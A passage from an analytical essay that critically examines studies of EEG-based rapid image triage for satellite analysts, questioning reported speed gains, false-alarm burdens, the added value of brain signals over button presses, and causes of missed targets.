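With only seven analysts, the study could not establish that triage did not reduce accuracy. Mathan and colleagues found no significant difference in hit rates or false positives, and concluded that the extra speed had not compromised detection. But if the two conditions are again treated as separate groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hit rate runs from about 6 percentage points worse with triage to 24 points better. A test that paired each analyst's two results might have narrowed that range.

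The two hit rates also measure different things. In the hand search, the analyst had to find the missile site. With triage, a site counted as a hit if a hotspot overlapped it, even though the analyst still had to zoom in and recognise it. The 96% is therefore an upper limit on the share of sites the analysts would have reported.

### DARPA's percentages

Kruse listed three gains from the programme's first phase: 555% for missile sites at ten chips a second, 640% for helipads at the same rate, and 1,696% for helipads at five a second. The first is probably Honeywell's result, since the target and the rate match. If so, the percentages are ratios of the new speed to the old, because Honeywell's speeds fit a search 5.55 times as fast. An increase of 555% would make it 6.55 times as fast.

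Oddly, the largest gain came from the slowest display, even though showing a scene at five chips a second takes twice as long as at ten. If the two helipad teams used chips of the same size and showed all the ground, the third team's analysts must have searched by hand about five times more slowly than the second team's, which raises the ratio as much as faster triage would. Otherwise, the third team must have used larger chips or skipped some of the ground. None of these explanations would mean that its decoder was better.

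Kruse's example scene would take an estimated 135 minutes by hand and about ten by triage, a ratio of 13.5. But in these tests the teams scored the chips the decoder had marked before an analyst reviewed them. If the decoder marked 10% of the 3,300 chips and the analyst spent two seconds on each, checking would add 11 minutes and cut the ratio to about 6.4.

### How good were the hand searches?

In DARPA's standard comparison, analysts searched by hand until they thought they had found every target. This is close to how they work, but it lets each analyst decide how to balance speed against accuracy. A thorough analyst may spend the last half-hour rechecking areas that contain no targets, which makes triage look faster by comparison. An analyst in a hurry may finish quickly but miss most of the targets.

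The UCSD test shows how much results can vary between analysts. Its three volunteers searched one part of a satellite image for helipads by hand, and on another day searched a different part using triage at 12 chips a second.

| Analyst | By hand: helipads reported | By hand: time | Triage: targets flagged | Triage: time | Triage: empty chips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 113 | 36 min | 93 of 106 | 42 min | 5,149 |
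| 2 | 37 of 113 | 14 min | 103 of 114 | 37 min | 1,859 |
| 3 | 11 of 113 | 51 min | 100 of 114 | 45 min | 2,153 |
| Average | 28 of 113 | 34 min | 99 of 111 | 41 min | 3,054 |

Analysts found 89% of targets with triage and 25% by hand, and triage took seven minutes longer. But Makeig warned against relying on the hand searches and called the speeds "likely unrepresentative". The team realised only just before the analysts arrived that it needed hand searches, and the analysts did them quickly and inaccurately, perhaps because of how the team worded the instructions.

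The analysts also searched unequal areas. The first searched 230 million pixels by hand and the other two searched 460 million each, yet Makeig lists 113 helipads for all three. If the smaller area contained fewer helipads, the first analyst found a larger share than 36 out of 113. The second analyst covered 33 million pixels a minute and the first about 6 million, so a speed-up would be about five times as large if measured against the first analyst rather than the second.

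The analysts also reported only how many helipads they had seen, not where, so nobody could count false alarms, and some of the 28 may have been mistakes. For the triage session, the team picked an area dense with helipads and doubled the magnification to make them easier to spot. The test is useful for studying triage, but it cannot show how much faster triage was than a competent hand search.

One way to avoid the problem is to give both methods the same amount of time. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) did this, without EEG, in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*. They asked 44 students to look for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes, half of which contained him. Each scene was on the screen for 2.4 seconds in total, either whole or as 16 pieces shown one after another in the same spot for 150 milliseconds each.

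The students spotted Waldo 65% of the time in the stream of pieces and 50% of the time in the whole picture. With the stream, they also reported him more often when he wasn't there, in 17% of scenes without him compared with 10%. After subtracting false alarms from hits, the stream's advantage was about ten percentage points. In a later experiment with 49 students, it was only three points. The hit rate was 78% when the pieces all appeared in one spot, but 51% when each appeared at its proper place on the screen and the students had to follow them with their eyes.

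So rapid presentation helps people who are short of time, but the benefits are modest compared with a sixfold gain in speed, and they come with more false alarms. In a pilot study for the same experiments, 12 people who could stop whenever they liked took an average of 4.2 seconds per picture and found 88% of the targets. The extra time seems to help self-paced searchers find targets, and a ratio of speeds doesn't account for this.

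Students searching for Waldo are very different from analysts searching for helipads. The whole Waldo picture also fitted on one screen, whereas analysts have to scroll and zoom through a satellite scene, so rapid presentation may save them more time. An equal-time test with satellite scenes could measure this directly. Each analyst would have, for example, 20 minutes in total per scene, including pauses and checking, and the researchers would then count confirmed targets.

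### False alarms when targets are rare

The UCSD system flagged 89% of the targets but also thousands of empty chips. The share of flags that are correct depends on the hit rate *h*, the false-positive rate *f*, and the share *p* of all chips that contain a target.

share of flags that are real = *hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On average, the analysts saw 16,662 chips, of which 111 contained targets, so *p* was 0.67%. The hit rate was 99 out of 111, or 89%. The false-positive rate was 3,054 out of 16,551 empty chips, or 18%. Using unrounded values,

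0.0059 ÷ (0.0059 + 0.1833) = 0.031

Only about 3% of the flagged chips contained a target. The analyst would have to check about 32 chips for each real one.

The next table keeps UCSD's hit rate and false-positive rate and changes only *p*.

| Chips that contain a target | Flags that are real | Chips to check per real target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 1 in 150 (UCSD) | 3.1% | 32 |
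| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 208 |

In laboratory experiments, several per cent of the pictures often contain targets, partly because the decoder needs examples to learn from. A real search for missile sites might find only one or two in a scene of more than 2,000 chips. A decoder that produces a manageable list in the laboratory could therefore overwhelm the analyst with false alarms in a real search, even if its AUROC stayed the same.

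The UCSD system would have needed a false-positive rate of 0.6%, about a thirtieth of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be real without losing any hits. The balance between false alarms and misses was different in four of the team's earlier sessions, in which people who weren't government analysts looked for airplanes. The system flagged only 7% of the empty chips, and 12% of its flags were real, but it missed 24% of the airplanes. These targets were also easier, because the team had placed clear pictures of airplanes near the centres of the chips.

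All three analysts had hit rates of 88% to 90%, but the false-positive rate was 32% for the first analyst and 11% and 13% for the other two. The first analyst had also reported many more targets that weren't there. Three people are too few to tell which false-positive rate is typical.

### How long does checking take?

Makeig's triage times cover the bursts and the pauses between them. They don't include a full check of everything that the system flagged.

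The average analyst had 99 + 3,054 = 3,153 flagged chips. Checking them one by one, at an assumed two seconds each, would add 105 minutes to the 41 minutes of triage, for a total of nearly two and a half hours. The checking would take the first analyst 175 minutes and the second 65. An analyst may need less than two seconds for an obviously empty patch of roofs and more for a helipad half hidden at the edge of a chip, but even one second per chip would more than double the average triage time.

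In practice, an analyst wouldn't check the chips one at a time, because each burst covered a single neighbourhood and many of the flagged chips were next to one another. The helipads were also concentrated in only 45 of the 343 bursts. The flagged chips came only from bursts in which the analyst had reported a target.

Even if every chip in a burst was flagged, the 3,153 flagged chips would fill 65 bursts, so the analyst would have at least 65 neighbourhoods to inspect on the map. At ten seconds each, that would take 11 minutes. If the flags were spread over 150 neighbourhoods, it would take 25. The whole search would last between 52 and 66 minutes instead of 146.

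Whether triage is faster therefore depends on the checking method. Searching by hand, the analysts reported 0.8 helipads a minute. Triage would yield 1.9 a minute with 11 minutes of checking, but 0.7 with 105 minutes. This comparison is rough because the last helipads in a scene are harder to find than the first. A hand search that continued until it had found 89% of the helipads would probably have slowed down considerably.

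Honeywell's analysts had far fewer false alarms to check than UCSD's false-positive rate would have produced. At that rate, a scene of 200 square kilometres, which contains about 2,200 chips, would produce about 400 false alarms, whereas Mathan and colleagues report an average of 3.9. Merging neighbouring scores into hotspots accounts for some of the difference. The targets were also more distinctive, since a missile site typically has several launchers in a ring with paths between them.

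Still, the figure is surprisingly good. If each false hotspot corresponded to one chip, the false-positive rate would be about 0.2%. With that rate and a hit rate of 96%, a system that only divided chips into flagged and unflagged would already have an AUROC of 0.98. Honeywell's earlier pilot with ships reached 0.90 and 0.91. Adding key presses to the EEG may have helped the later system, and so may the easier targets, but another team would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on so few false alarms.

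If we accept the 3.9 figure, an analyst might have ten hotspots to inspect in a scene, which would take less than two minutes at ten seconds each. Triage of an average scene then takes roughly nine minutes, with four minutes of pictures, about three of pauses and nearly two of checking. The hand search took 22 minutes, so triage was about two and a half times as fast. Fitting the cap and calibrating the decoder also take time, which matters little over a day of searching but could cancel the gain on a single scene.

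Sajda and colleagues at Columbia came closer to timing the whole job. They had five people search a satellite image of 27,552 by 16,324 pixels for missile sites, and plotted the number of targets found against time. In the triage condition, the count stays at zero for nearly five minutes while the analyst watches the chips, then climbs steeply as the analyst jumps from one high-scoring place to the next. Over the search, the analysts found targets about four times as fast as in the hand search, with fewer false alarms.

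Computer vision software contributed to that gain by first reducing the image to its 40 most promising places. The analysts then saw chips of those places mixed with 760 others at five a second, which takes 2 minutes 40 seconds without breaks. Without an EEG cap, an analyst could have looked at just the 40 places for five seconds each in 3 minutes 20 seconds. The experiment compared the complete system with an unaided hand search, so it doesn't show how much of the fourfold gain came from the software.

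The largest of these tests came in NIA's second phase. Kruse's goal for that phase was to raise throughput by 300% while finding at least as many targets as an unassisted analyst. Twelve Defense Department analysts searched scenes of 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and urban helipads, using both the NIA systems and traditional methods. Seffers reported, from programme documents, an improvement of 600% or more, but gave no hit rates, false alarms or search times. Hughes, the programme's manager, was more cautious, telling Seffers that he expected the method to "at least double" the rate at which an analyst could search terrain, and that researchers would not know the exact gain until they had evaluated the final tests.

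## Does the brain signal add anything to what the analyst can report?

On the evidence so far, the brain signal probably adds little to what the analyst can report. EEG can help show which image chip an analyst reacted to, but a button press can partly show this too. In the UCSD test, the analysts' own answers after each burst of images seem to account for most of the system's accuracy.

DARPA's managers hoped the brain signal would add to what the analyst can report. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort*, Kruse told a conference in 2005 that an analyst's brain registers a discovery "long before" the analyst becomes aware of it, and can signal it three times faster than the analyst can respond. Seffers wrote that the P300 comes within 300 milliseconds, before the analyst consciously realises that the picture is interesting. Press coverage of Columbia's system made the same point. Edwards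 (2010), in *Human brain to help computers analyze images*, wrote that the brain can react to an interesting picture before the person is aware of it, and Popular Science's *New Brain-Machine Interface Taps Human Smarts to Enhance Computers’ Abilities* credited the "subconscious".

These statements combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that the brain signal comes earlier than a key press, that it is easier to match to a particular chip, and that it catches targets the analyst never notices. For example, a system could benefit from better timing without catching any targets the analyst fails to notice.

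### Is the signal earlier?

Kruse's factor of three probably comes from comparing an ordinary reaction time with the timing of the brain signal in Thorpe's experiment, *Speed of processing in the human visual system*. The ERPs for animal and non-animal photographs diverged at 150 milliseconds, while people take 400 to 450 milliseconds on average to respond by hand in tasks like this.

The experiment shows that by 150 milliseconds the brain had enough information to treat the two groups of photographs differently, but nobody measured when the volunteers became aware of an animal. Reaction time is a poor substitute because it includes choosing and making a movement. People can also respond much faster than the average suggests. Their quickest hand responses to animals come at about 250 milliseconds, and they can turn their eyes towards one in as little as 120 milliseconds.

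The early difference may not reflect recognition. Photographs of animals contain fur and eyes, while landscapes contain horizons and sky, so the brain might respond differently to the two groups before it has identified anything. Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition*, tested this with two kinds of task. When volunteers looked for animals throughout, as in Thorpe's experiment, the ERPs diverged at 137 milliseconds. In the other task, a word such as "dog" named a new target before each picture, and every picture was a target for some volunteers and a non-target for others, so differences between the pictures could not explain a difference in the ERPs. In this task, the earliest reliable signal came between about 150 and 300 milliseconds, and it was later on trials where the volunteer responded later.

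Johnson and Olshausen concluded that the early signal came from features of the images and that recognition took longer. However, they acknowledged that VanRullen and Thorpe had also balanced the pictures in an earlier experiment and still found a difference at about 150 milliseconds, though with a different pattern across the scalp. People may therefore recognise some pictures that quickly, but designers of a decoder cannot assume that recognition always takes 150 milliseconds.

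The decoders get much of their information from later brain activity. For one UCSD analyst, the largest peaks came at about 350 and 550 milliseconds, by which time many people would already have pressed a key. Johnson and Olshausen (2005) note in *The earliest EEG signatures of object recognition in a cued-target task* that reaction times often precede the peak of the P300.

A signal that arrives 300 milliseconds earlier would also make no practical difference in a search that lasts half an hour. The software has to collect half a second to a second of EEG after each chip, and UCSD's system gave its results after the burst had finished.

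### Which chip did the analyst mean?

Better timing matters more, because at ten chips a second a small error points to the wrong chip. Software can estimate which chip prompted a key press by subtracting the analyst's average reaction time. If the analyst's reaction times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the estimate will be right only 38% of the time. It will be within one chip of the right one 87% of the time, and within two chips 99% of the time.

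EEG should do better because it doesn't depend on how long the analyst takes to move a finger. But its timing also varies, because a difficult picture delays both the brain's response and the key press. Several experiments have found that the P300 comes later when the reaction time is longer, although researchers dispute how close the link is. Suppose that evaluating the picture contributes a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds to the reaction time, and choosing and making the movement contributes 80. If the two are independent, their squares add, so the total standard deviation is 100 milliseconds. A brain signal with only the 60-millisecond variation would identify the right chip 60% of the time, compared with 38% for the key press. But this assumes that the decoder has detected the brain's response, which is much harder than detecting a key press.

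Honeywell used both signals. Mathan and colleagues gave the EEG score twice the weight of the key-press score because the EEG timing was better. The next table illustrates this with invented scores for a burst in which chip 20 contains a missile site and the analyst presses the key once.

| Chip | EEG score | Key-press score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 20 (target) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
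| 21 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.47 |

The key press gives all three neighbouring chips the same score, and the EEG identifies the right one. The key press also helps reject chip 35, which has a high EEG score by chance. So each signal can be used to correct errors in the other.

Mathan and colleagues published results only for EEG and key presses combined, so we can't tell how many of the missile sites the key presses would have found alone. They also note that key presses work better than EEG for some people, citing Gerson, Parra and Sajda, *Cortical origins of response time variability during rapid discrimination of visual objects* (2005). A fixed weighting of two to one could therefore make the results worse for those analysts.

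An approximate location may also be good enough. A system without EEG could mark five chips for every key press, which in the example above would nearly always include the right one. If an analyst pressed the key for ten real targets and ten false alarms in a scene, there would be 100 chips to check, which would take a little over three minutes at two seconds each. When neighbouring chips show neighbouring ground, the analyst could look at all five together on the map.

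Makeig also objected that pressing a key in the middle of a burst might distract the analyst from the next chips. UCSD's analysts therefore answered only once, at the end. This avoids the distraction but leaves 49 chips to choose from, which makes the EEG more useful.

EEG may also provide details that a single key press cannot. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* used a signal called the N2pc, which occurs 170 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears and is stronger on the side of the head opposite the target. Eleven volunteers looked for airplanes in aerial pictures, and the signal carried information about how far left or right the airplane was, which the P300 alone doesn't provide. The N2pc is small, though, at 2 to 3 microvolts, and an analyst who is about to check the chip can find the airplane anyway.

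### What if the analyst reports nothing?

A brain signal would be most valuable if it caught targets that the analyst fails to report. UCSD's system could not do this, because it set every score to zero in any burst that the analyst reported as empty.

Makeig explains that the team had looked in its pilot data for "unconscious" detections, where the brain responded to a target but the person did not report it. The team could not identify them with confidence from single showings, and scoring those bursts produced too many false alarms. The team had also trained the decoder only on bursts that the person had reported correctly, so the training data had no examples of the response to an unreported target.

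The zeroing rule has a large effect on the system's published accuracy. Makeig gives three AUROCs, averaged over the three analysts:

- **All bursts:** 0.88.
- **Bursts that the analyst reported correctly:** 0.97.
- **Correctly reported bursts that contained a target:** 0.67.

The 0.97 looks like the work of an excellent decoder, but most of it comes from the analysts. Only 45 of the 343 bursts contained helipads, so about seven-eighths of the empty chips were in bursts with no target. When the analyst correctly reported such a burst as empty, all its chips scored zero, and any helipad with a score above zero automatically outranked them. If the decoder had guessed at random in the remaining bursts, the AUROC would still have been about

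⅞ × 1 + ⅛ × 0.5 = 0.94

Replacing the 0.5 with the decoder's actual 0.67 gives 0.96, which is close to the published figure. The EEG therefore contributed only 0.02 or 0.03.

The hit rate of 89% may not have come from the EEG. Makeig doesn't say how high a chip had to score to count as a detection. But for each of the three analysts, the number of flagged chips (hits plus false alarms) is within two of a multiple of 49, the number of chips in a burst. Three unrelated totals would all come that close only about once in a thousand times. The team probably counted every chip with a score above zero, which means every chip in every burst where the analyst had reported a target.

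If so, we can calculate how well the system would have done without EEG by giving every chip in a reported burst a score of 1 and every other chip a score of 0. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (1 + *h* − *f*) ÷ 2, where *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. For the second analyst, this is (1 + 0.90 − 0.11) ÷ 2, or about 0.90.

| Analyst | Chips flagged | Nearest number of whole bursts | AUROC from reports alone | Published AUROC, with EEG |
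|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,242 | 107 (5,243 chips) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 40 (1,960 chips) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2,253 | 46 (2,254 chips) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Average | 3,152 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

For all three analysts, the EEG adds about 0.03. An analyst pressing a button, without an EEG cap, could have produced the same list of neighbourhoods to check in the same time.

The EEG did help rank the chips within a burst. With a within-burst AUROC of 0.67, a single target among 49 chips would rank 17th on average, compared with 25th in a random order. This was a hard test, since some chips showed only part of a helipad and 11 of the 45 bursts contained more than three targets. In the training sessions, where the targets were mostly clear airplanes and no burst had more than one, the AUROC within correctly reported bursts averaged 0.90, which would put the target about sixth. EEG can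 therefore narrow down a burst quite well under good conditions, once the analyst has reported a target in it.

### Evidence for unreported detections

A later UCSD experiment, in which volunteers looked for airplanes, was more encouraging about unreported targets. In bursts where the volunteer had missed an airplane, the EEG scores had a median AUROC of 0.83, nearly as high as the 0.87 for all bursts, so the brain's response carried information that the volunteers' answers left out.

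The detections may still have been conscious. The volunteers answered yes or no after the burst, up to three and a half seconds after the airplane appeared. They might have glimpsed it and then doubted themselves, or forgotten it as dozens more pictures went by. Asking how confident they were would have helped separate these cases from airplanes they never noticed.

The origin of the signal might not matter to an intelligence agency if it led to more targets, but targets are rare. On average, UCSD's three analysts had about 13,500 chips in bursts they reported as empty, and only about 13 of those chips contained a helipad. Suppose the decoder scored these chips with an AUROC of 0.83, and the scores for targets and empty chips followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to recover 70% of the missed helipads would also flag about 20% of the empty chips. The analyst would gain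 nine helipads but have to check nearly 2,800 empty chips, or about 300 for each helipad. At two seconds per chip, this would take an hour and a half.

That might be worthwhile for a missile site that an analyst must not miss, but it would use up the time that triage is supposed to save. It also makes the zeroing rule easier to understand, since the EEG can contain information about unreported targets and still produce too many false alarms to be useful.

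### Does the P300 mark awareness?

Neuroscientists disagree about how the P300 relates to consciousness. Supporters of the global workspace theory, notably Stanislas Dehaene, regard it as a sign that information has become conscious and available to many parts of the brain at once. Some of their evidence comes from the attentional blink, a brief period after one target appears when people often miss the next. The second target produces a clear P300 when people report seeing it and little or none when they don't.

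Critics reply that people who report a target have not only seen it but also decided that it matters to the task and prepared to answer, and the P300 may reflect those later steps. In the oddball task, volunteers can see an irrelevant rare letter as clearly as the target, yet it evokes little of the late P300, so seeing something clearly is evidently not enough to produce the full response.

Johnson and Olshausen's 2005 experiments partly support the critics. They reversed the usual order, so that 12 volunteers saw a picture for 1.25 seconds and then, when ready, read a word and decided whether it matched. The volunteers had plenty of time to recognise the object before the word appeared, but matching words still evoked the same kind of signal that matching pictures had in the usual order. The signal also shrank when the task was harder. Johnson and Olshausen concluded that it resembles the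 P300 and reflects a decision made after perception.

This separates the signal from recognising an object, but not entirely from awareness. The volunteers could become aware of a match only when they read the word, so a supporter of Dehaene's view could say that the signal marked the moment they became aware of it.

One side holds that the P300 marks the moment when a target becomes conscious, and the other that it reflects a decision about something the person has already perceived. On either account, it can't reveal a target long before the person is aware of it. Kruse's claim is more plausible for earlier brain activity, though the decoders don't mainly use that activity. VanRullen, who studies the speed of vision, argues that rapid early recognition doesn't lead directly to conscious perception, and that people's conscious reports take about 100 milliseconds longer to agree with their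 behaviour.

A decoder that depends on the P300 works best for objects the analyst is looking for and has noticed. If an analyst searching for helipads spots an unexpected missile launcher, the P300 may be weak because the launcher isn't part of the task, but the analyst can still report it.

### Comparisons with a button alone

The most direct way to measure the value of EEG is to compare it with a button response to the same rapidly shown images. Sajda, Gerson and Parra (2003) did this in *High-throughput image search via single-trial event detection*, using pictures of natural scenes shown for 50 to 200 milliseconds each. Volunteers wore 87 electrodes and held down a button, which they released when they recognised a target. Each run had 100 pictures and a 50% chance of containing one target.

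Sajda, Gerson and Parra found that EEG detected targets more accurately than the button "in many cases", though not in all. *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination*, from the same line of work, also reports that EEG improved image search compared with a behavioural response alone. These are the strongest results for EEG, and a reason not to generalise too far from UCSD's three analysts. But accuracy on single pictures matters less when an analyst can check several neighbouring chips at a glance.

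No one appears to have made this kind of comparison with professional analysts and real satellite scenes, although DARPA asked for a comparison of triage with and without brain signals in its original call. UCSD and Honeywell both compared their systems with searching by hand. Honeywell recorded EEG and key presses for the same chips, so it could have scored each signal separately and made the comparison DARPA wanted without running another session.

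Makeig thought that UCSD's method of dividing a scene into chips and choosing their order could be the basis for better search software, even without EEG. He expected EEG to eventually be most useful in some untested combination of classifying images, monitoring analysts and giving them feedback, partly to train them.

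## Which targets does it miss, and why?

Brain-signal triage tends to miss targets that look unusual, lie at the edge of a chip or follow closely after another target. Often the analyst doesn't have time to see the target, so there is no response for the decoder to find. In other cases the analyst sees it, but the response comes late or looks much like the response to something irrelevant. Rare targets are also easier to miss, because people need stronger evidence before they report something they hardly ever find.

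### Unusual and faint targets

Some of the clearest evidence comes from airport security. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, recorded EEG from 12 working baggage screeners. The screeners watched bursts of 50 X-ray chips, shown at ten a second, and said after each burst whether it had contained a threat. Sixty of the 100 bursts contained one. Half of the threats were a type of weapon that looks much the same in every bag, and half were a type whose appearance varies. The other 40 bursts included a chip from a bag that had held a weapon and was X-rayed again without it, so the researchers could compare responses to nearly identical pictures.

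Weapons with a typical appearance evoked a clear P300, with peaks at about 400 and 600 milliseconds. For weapons that vary in appearance, the researchers found no difference between bags with the weapon and the same bags without it.

The screeners' answers suggest why. They reported a threat in about a quarter of the bursts that had none, so some of their correct reports must have been guesses. The last column estimates how many weapons they noticed, assuming that when they noticed nothing, they guessed "threat" equally often in bursts with and without a weapon.

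| Weapon and view | Bursts reported as a threat | Estimated share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, from above | 98% | 97% |
| Typical, from the side | 65% | 51% |
| Variable, from above | 39% | 19% |
| Variable, from the side | 32% | 6% |
| None, from above | 25% | |
| None, from the side | 28% | |

On this estimate, the screeners noticed only about one in eight of the variable weapons. Trumbo and colleagues averaged the recordings for each type of weapon, including the bursts in which the screener had missed it. Even if every noticed weapon had evoked a full P300, the average response would have been about an eighth of the usual size. So the P300 is more probably missing because people seldom notice an unusual object at ten pictures a second than because their brains respond weakly to one they have noticed. If so, a better decoder would not help.

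The conditions were also favourable. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport security, had rated all the bags as easy, and every weapon fitted entirely inside its image chip.

More viewing time should reduce misses. DARPA's teams measured how long viewers needed to see a picture to detect the target in it, and Kruse shows the results for three targets. Viewers needed about 35 milliseconds for the most stereotypical target, 126 for the next and 199 for the least stereotypical. At ten chips a second, each chip stays up for 100 milliseconds, which is enough for only the first target. At five a second, each stays up for 200 milliseconds, just enough for all three. Three examples are too few to show how common targets that need longer viewing are, but they fit the Sandia result well.

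Low contrast seems to impair detection less, at least against a plain background. Lian, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm*, asked 18 volunteers to watch for one digit in a stream of digits, shown at five a second on a black screen. The digits ranged from white to a grey with 6% of white's colour values. Down to 12%, the P300 did not change significantly in size or timing. At 6%, it shrank from 8.9 to 7.8 microvolts and came 61 milliseconds later, and the decoder's accuracy fell from 80% to 75%.

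A faded digit keeps its familiar shape, while an unfamiliar object may be hard to recognise even in good light. But a satellite scene is much more cluttered than a black screen, so faint targets may cause more trouble there. Office lighting matters too, since the volunteers could hardly make out the two dimmest sets of digits with the room lights off.

### How fast is too fast?

The UCSD team tried speeds from 5 to 60 pictures a second while developing its system, and the decoder generally did better at the slower ones. Makeig gives AUROCs for four of these speeds. The table's results for the three fastest of those four come from the same type of classifier, which used only the strength of brain rhythms at different frequencies.

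| Pictures a second | Time per picture | AUROC | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 ms | 0.93 | Very conspicuous airplanes; the team had also changed some of the classifier's settings |
| 12 | 83 ms | 0.86 | One commercial map analyst; 0.95 when the classifier also used the shape of the response |
| 20 | 50 ms | 0.76 | Both airplanes and water tanks as targets |
| 60 | 17 ms | 0.77 | Very conspicuous airplanes |

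The result at 60 pictures a second looks surprisingly good, perhaps because the airplanes were easy to spot. All four results leave out the bursts that the viewer answered wrongly, so they measure only how well the decoder recognised responses to targets that viewers had reported. The team was developing its system rather than running a controlled comparison, so the table can't show how much each increase in speed reduced accuracy.

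Showing DARPA's test scene at five chips a second instead of ten would take five and a half minutes longer. With the earlier allowances for pauses and checking, the speed-up over a hand search would fall from 6.4 times to about 5. That seems worthwhile if the slower display lets the analyst see targets that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Targets at the edge of a chip

Analysts keep their eyes on the middle of the screen, and Kruse reports that they detect off-centre targets less well. A target can also lie across the boundary between two chips, so that neither shows all of it.

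How often this happens depends on the size of the target. Suppose that chips of width *w* fit together without overlapping, and that a square target of width *t* lies at a random position, lined up with the grid. The chance that one chip contains the whole target is

(1 − *t*/*w*)²

If a chip is 300 metres wide and a helipad is 30, the chance that the helipad falls entirely within one chip is 0.9², or 81%, so the grid cuts through about one helipad in five. For a missile site 150 metres wide, the chance is only 25%.

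If chips of width *w* overlap their neighbours by the target's width, *t*, at least one chip will contain the whole target. This multiplies the number of chips by 1 ÷ (1 − *t*/*w*)². For the helipads, the number rises from 3,300 to about 4,100, which take nearly seven minutes to show at ten a second. For the missile sites, it rises to 13,200, which take 22 minutes. A wide target might still be recognisable from half of its outline, so full overlap may not be worth the time.

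UCSD used overlapping chips in its test with analysts, but some chips still showed only part of a helipad. Makeig expected viewers to be less certain about these and to take longer to decide. Their brain responses would then come later and look less like the responses in the training data. Larger chips would split fewer helipads, but the team's preliminary results suggested that people would detect fewer of the targets in them.

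DARPA's other remedy was to shift each chip slightly so that the likely target sat in the middle. Computer vision software picked out objects that shared simple features with the target, such as edges and brightness. Kruse says all the targets in the validation set ended up better centred. This should raise detection, although better centring is not a measure of detection. Shifting the chips helps most when the target resembles what the software is looking for. A target with an unusual outline may stay at the edge of its chip, where the analyst is less likely to see it.

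### When one target hides the next

The attentional blink makes people miss a target that comes soon after another. *Symbiosis of executive and selective attention in working memory* describes the usual test, in which a new letter appears every 100 milliseconds and two of the letters are targets. People miss the second target more often when it comes two to seven places after the first, but not when it comes immediately after. According to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, the effect is strongest 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first target and fades by about 500.

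If the attentional blink runs from 200 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, it covers four chips at 10 or 12 a second and two at five a second. It may last longer with complicated pictures. In a pilot experiment by the UCSD team and its collaborators, volunteers looked for faces and watches among other detailed pictures. Noticing one target could impair recognition of the next for more than half a second, and the length of the effect depended on the kind of object.

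Real targets often come in groups. In UCSD's test with analysts, a single burst could contain up to seven helipads. The team's first pilot experiments were much easier, with at most one airplane per burst and none in the first or last half-second.

The order of the chips made targets more likely to appear in quick succession. UCSD's software showed neighbouring chips in groups of seven, in random order within each group, and each group took 0.6 seconds. Because the chips overlapped, the same helipad could appear twice within that time, and the second view could fall in the blink caused by the first. Missing the second view does no harm if the system has already flagged the helipad, though it lowers the AUROC, which counts every chip with a target. Missing a different helipad nearby is more serious.

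Makeig answered that any target hidden in this way would lie close to one the analyst had noticed. An analyst who zooms in on the first helipad has a good chance of finding its neighbour. If the software shuffled chips from the whole scene, fewer targets would appear in quick succession, but a hidden one could be anywhere in the scene. Keeping neighbouring chips together therefore seems better for clustered targets, provided the analyst searches the area around each hit.

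Selecting analysts who don't experience the blink would be difficult. Martens, Dun and colleagues (2010), in *A Quick Mind with Letters Can Be a Slow Mind with Natural Scenes*, studied "non-blinkers", who show no blink when picking letters out of a stream of digits. The same people can be slow with natural scenes, so a letter test would be a poor way to choose analysts for satellite imagery.

*On the Blink* (Müsch, Engel and Schneider, 2012) reports six experiments with faces in which the size of the effect depended on how closely the targets resembled the other pictures. Helipads among similar-looking flat roofs may therefore be harder to detect than ships on open water.

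### Startling pictures

A picture can hide a target in the next picture even if it contains no target itself. UCSD's collaborators showed eight volunteers natural scenes at 20 a second and asked whether each sequence had included an animal. All eight detected the same animals 15 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The misses therefore depended mostly on the pictures and their order, and much less on individual lapses of attention.

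The researchers compared 122 sequences in which everyone found the animal with 29 in which nobody did. In the hard sequences, the pictures just before and after the animal were more "surprising", meaning they differed abruptly from what came before, for example in brightness or colour. The animal pictures themselves were no more or less surprising than in the easy sequences, but they differed in contrast.

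The researchers tested whether surprise was the cause by rearranging sequences that everyone had got right, putting more surprising pictures next to the animal. New volunteers did significantly worse on the rearranged sequences than on the originals, even though the animal pictures were the same. In a satellite search, a bright roof or a sudden change from desert to city could make a target in a neighbouring chip easier to miss.

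A startling chip can also get a high score itself. Makeig warns that a jump from desert to city can produce an EEG response similar to the one a target produces. So a bright roof could both cause a false alarm and hide a real target beside it. A direct experiment showed the masking effect, but Makeig presents the false alarms as a concern behind the system's design and gives no count of them.

UCSD reduced the problem by keeping each burst within one neighbourhood, so the largest changes of scenery came between bursts. The team also suggested repeating the chips that follow a startling one, which would take little time if there were few of them. Its most ambitious idea was to filter the pictures so that they blended into one another. In one example, the filter toned down bright buildings and long outlines. This made sequences look smoother, but it could make a target harder to spot if the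 target is a bright building.

### Objects that look like targets

Many experiments make the decoder's job easier by showing targets among ordinary background pictures, with nothing else that stands out. Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, tested the effect of adding look-alikes. They analysed recordings from 17 people who had watched scenes of a simulated desert city at two a second. The targets were people carrying weapons. In one condition, none of the other scenes contained people. In the second, some showed unarmed people, who appeared about as often as armed ones.

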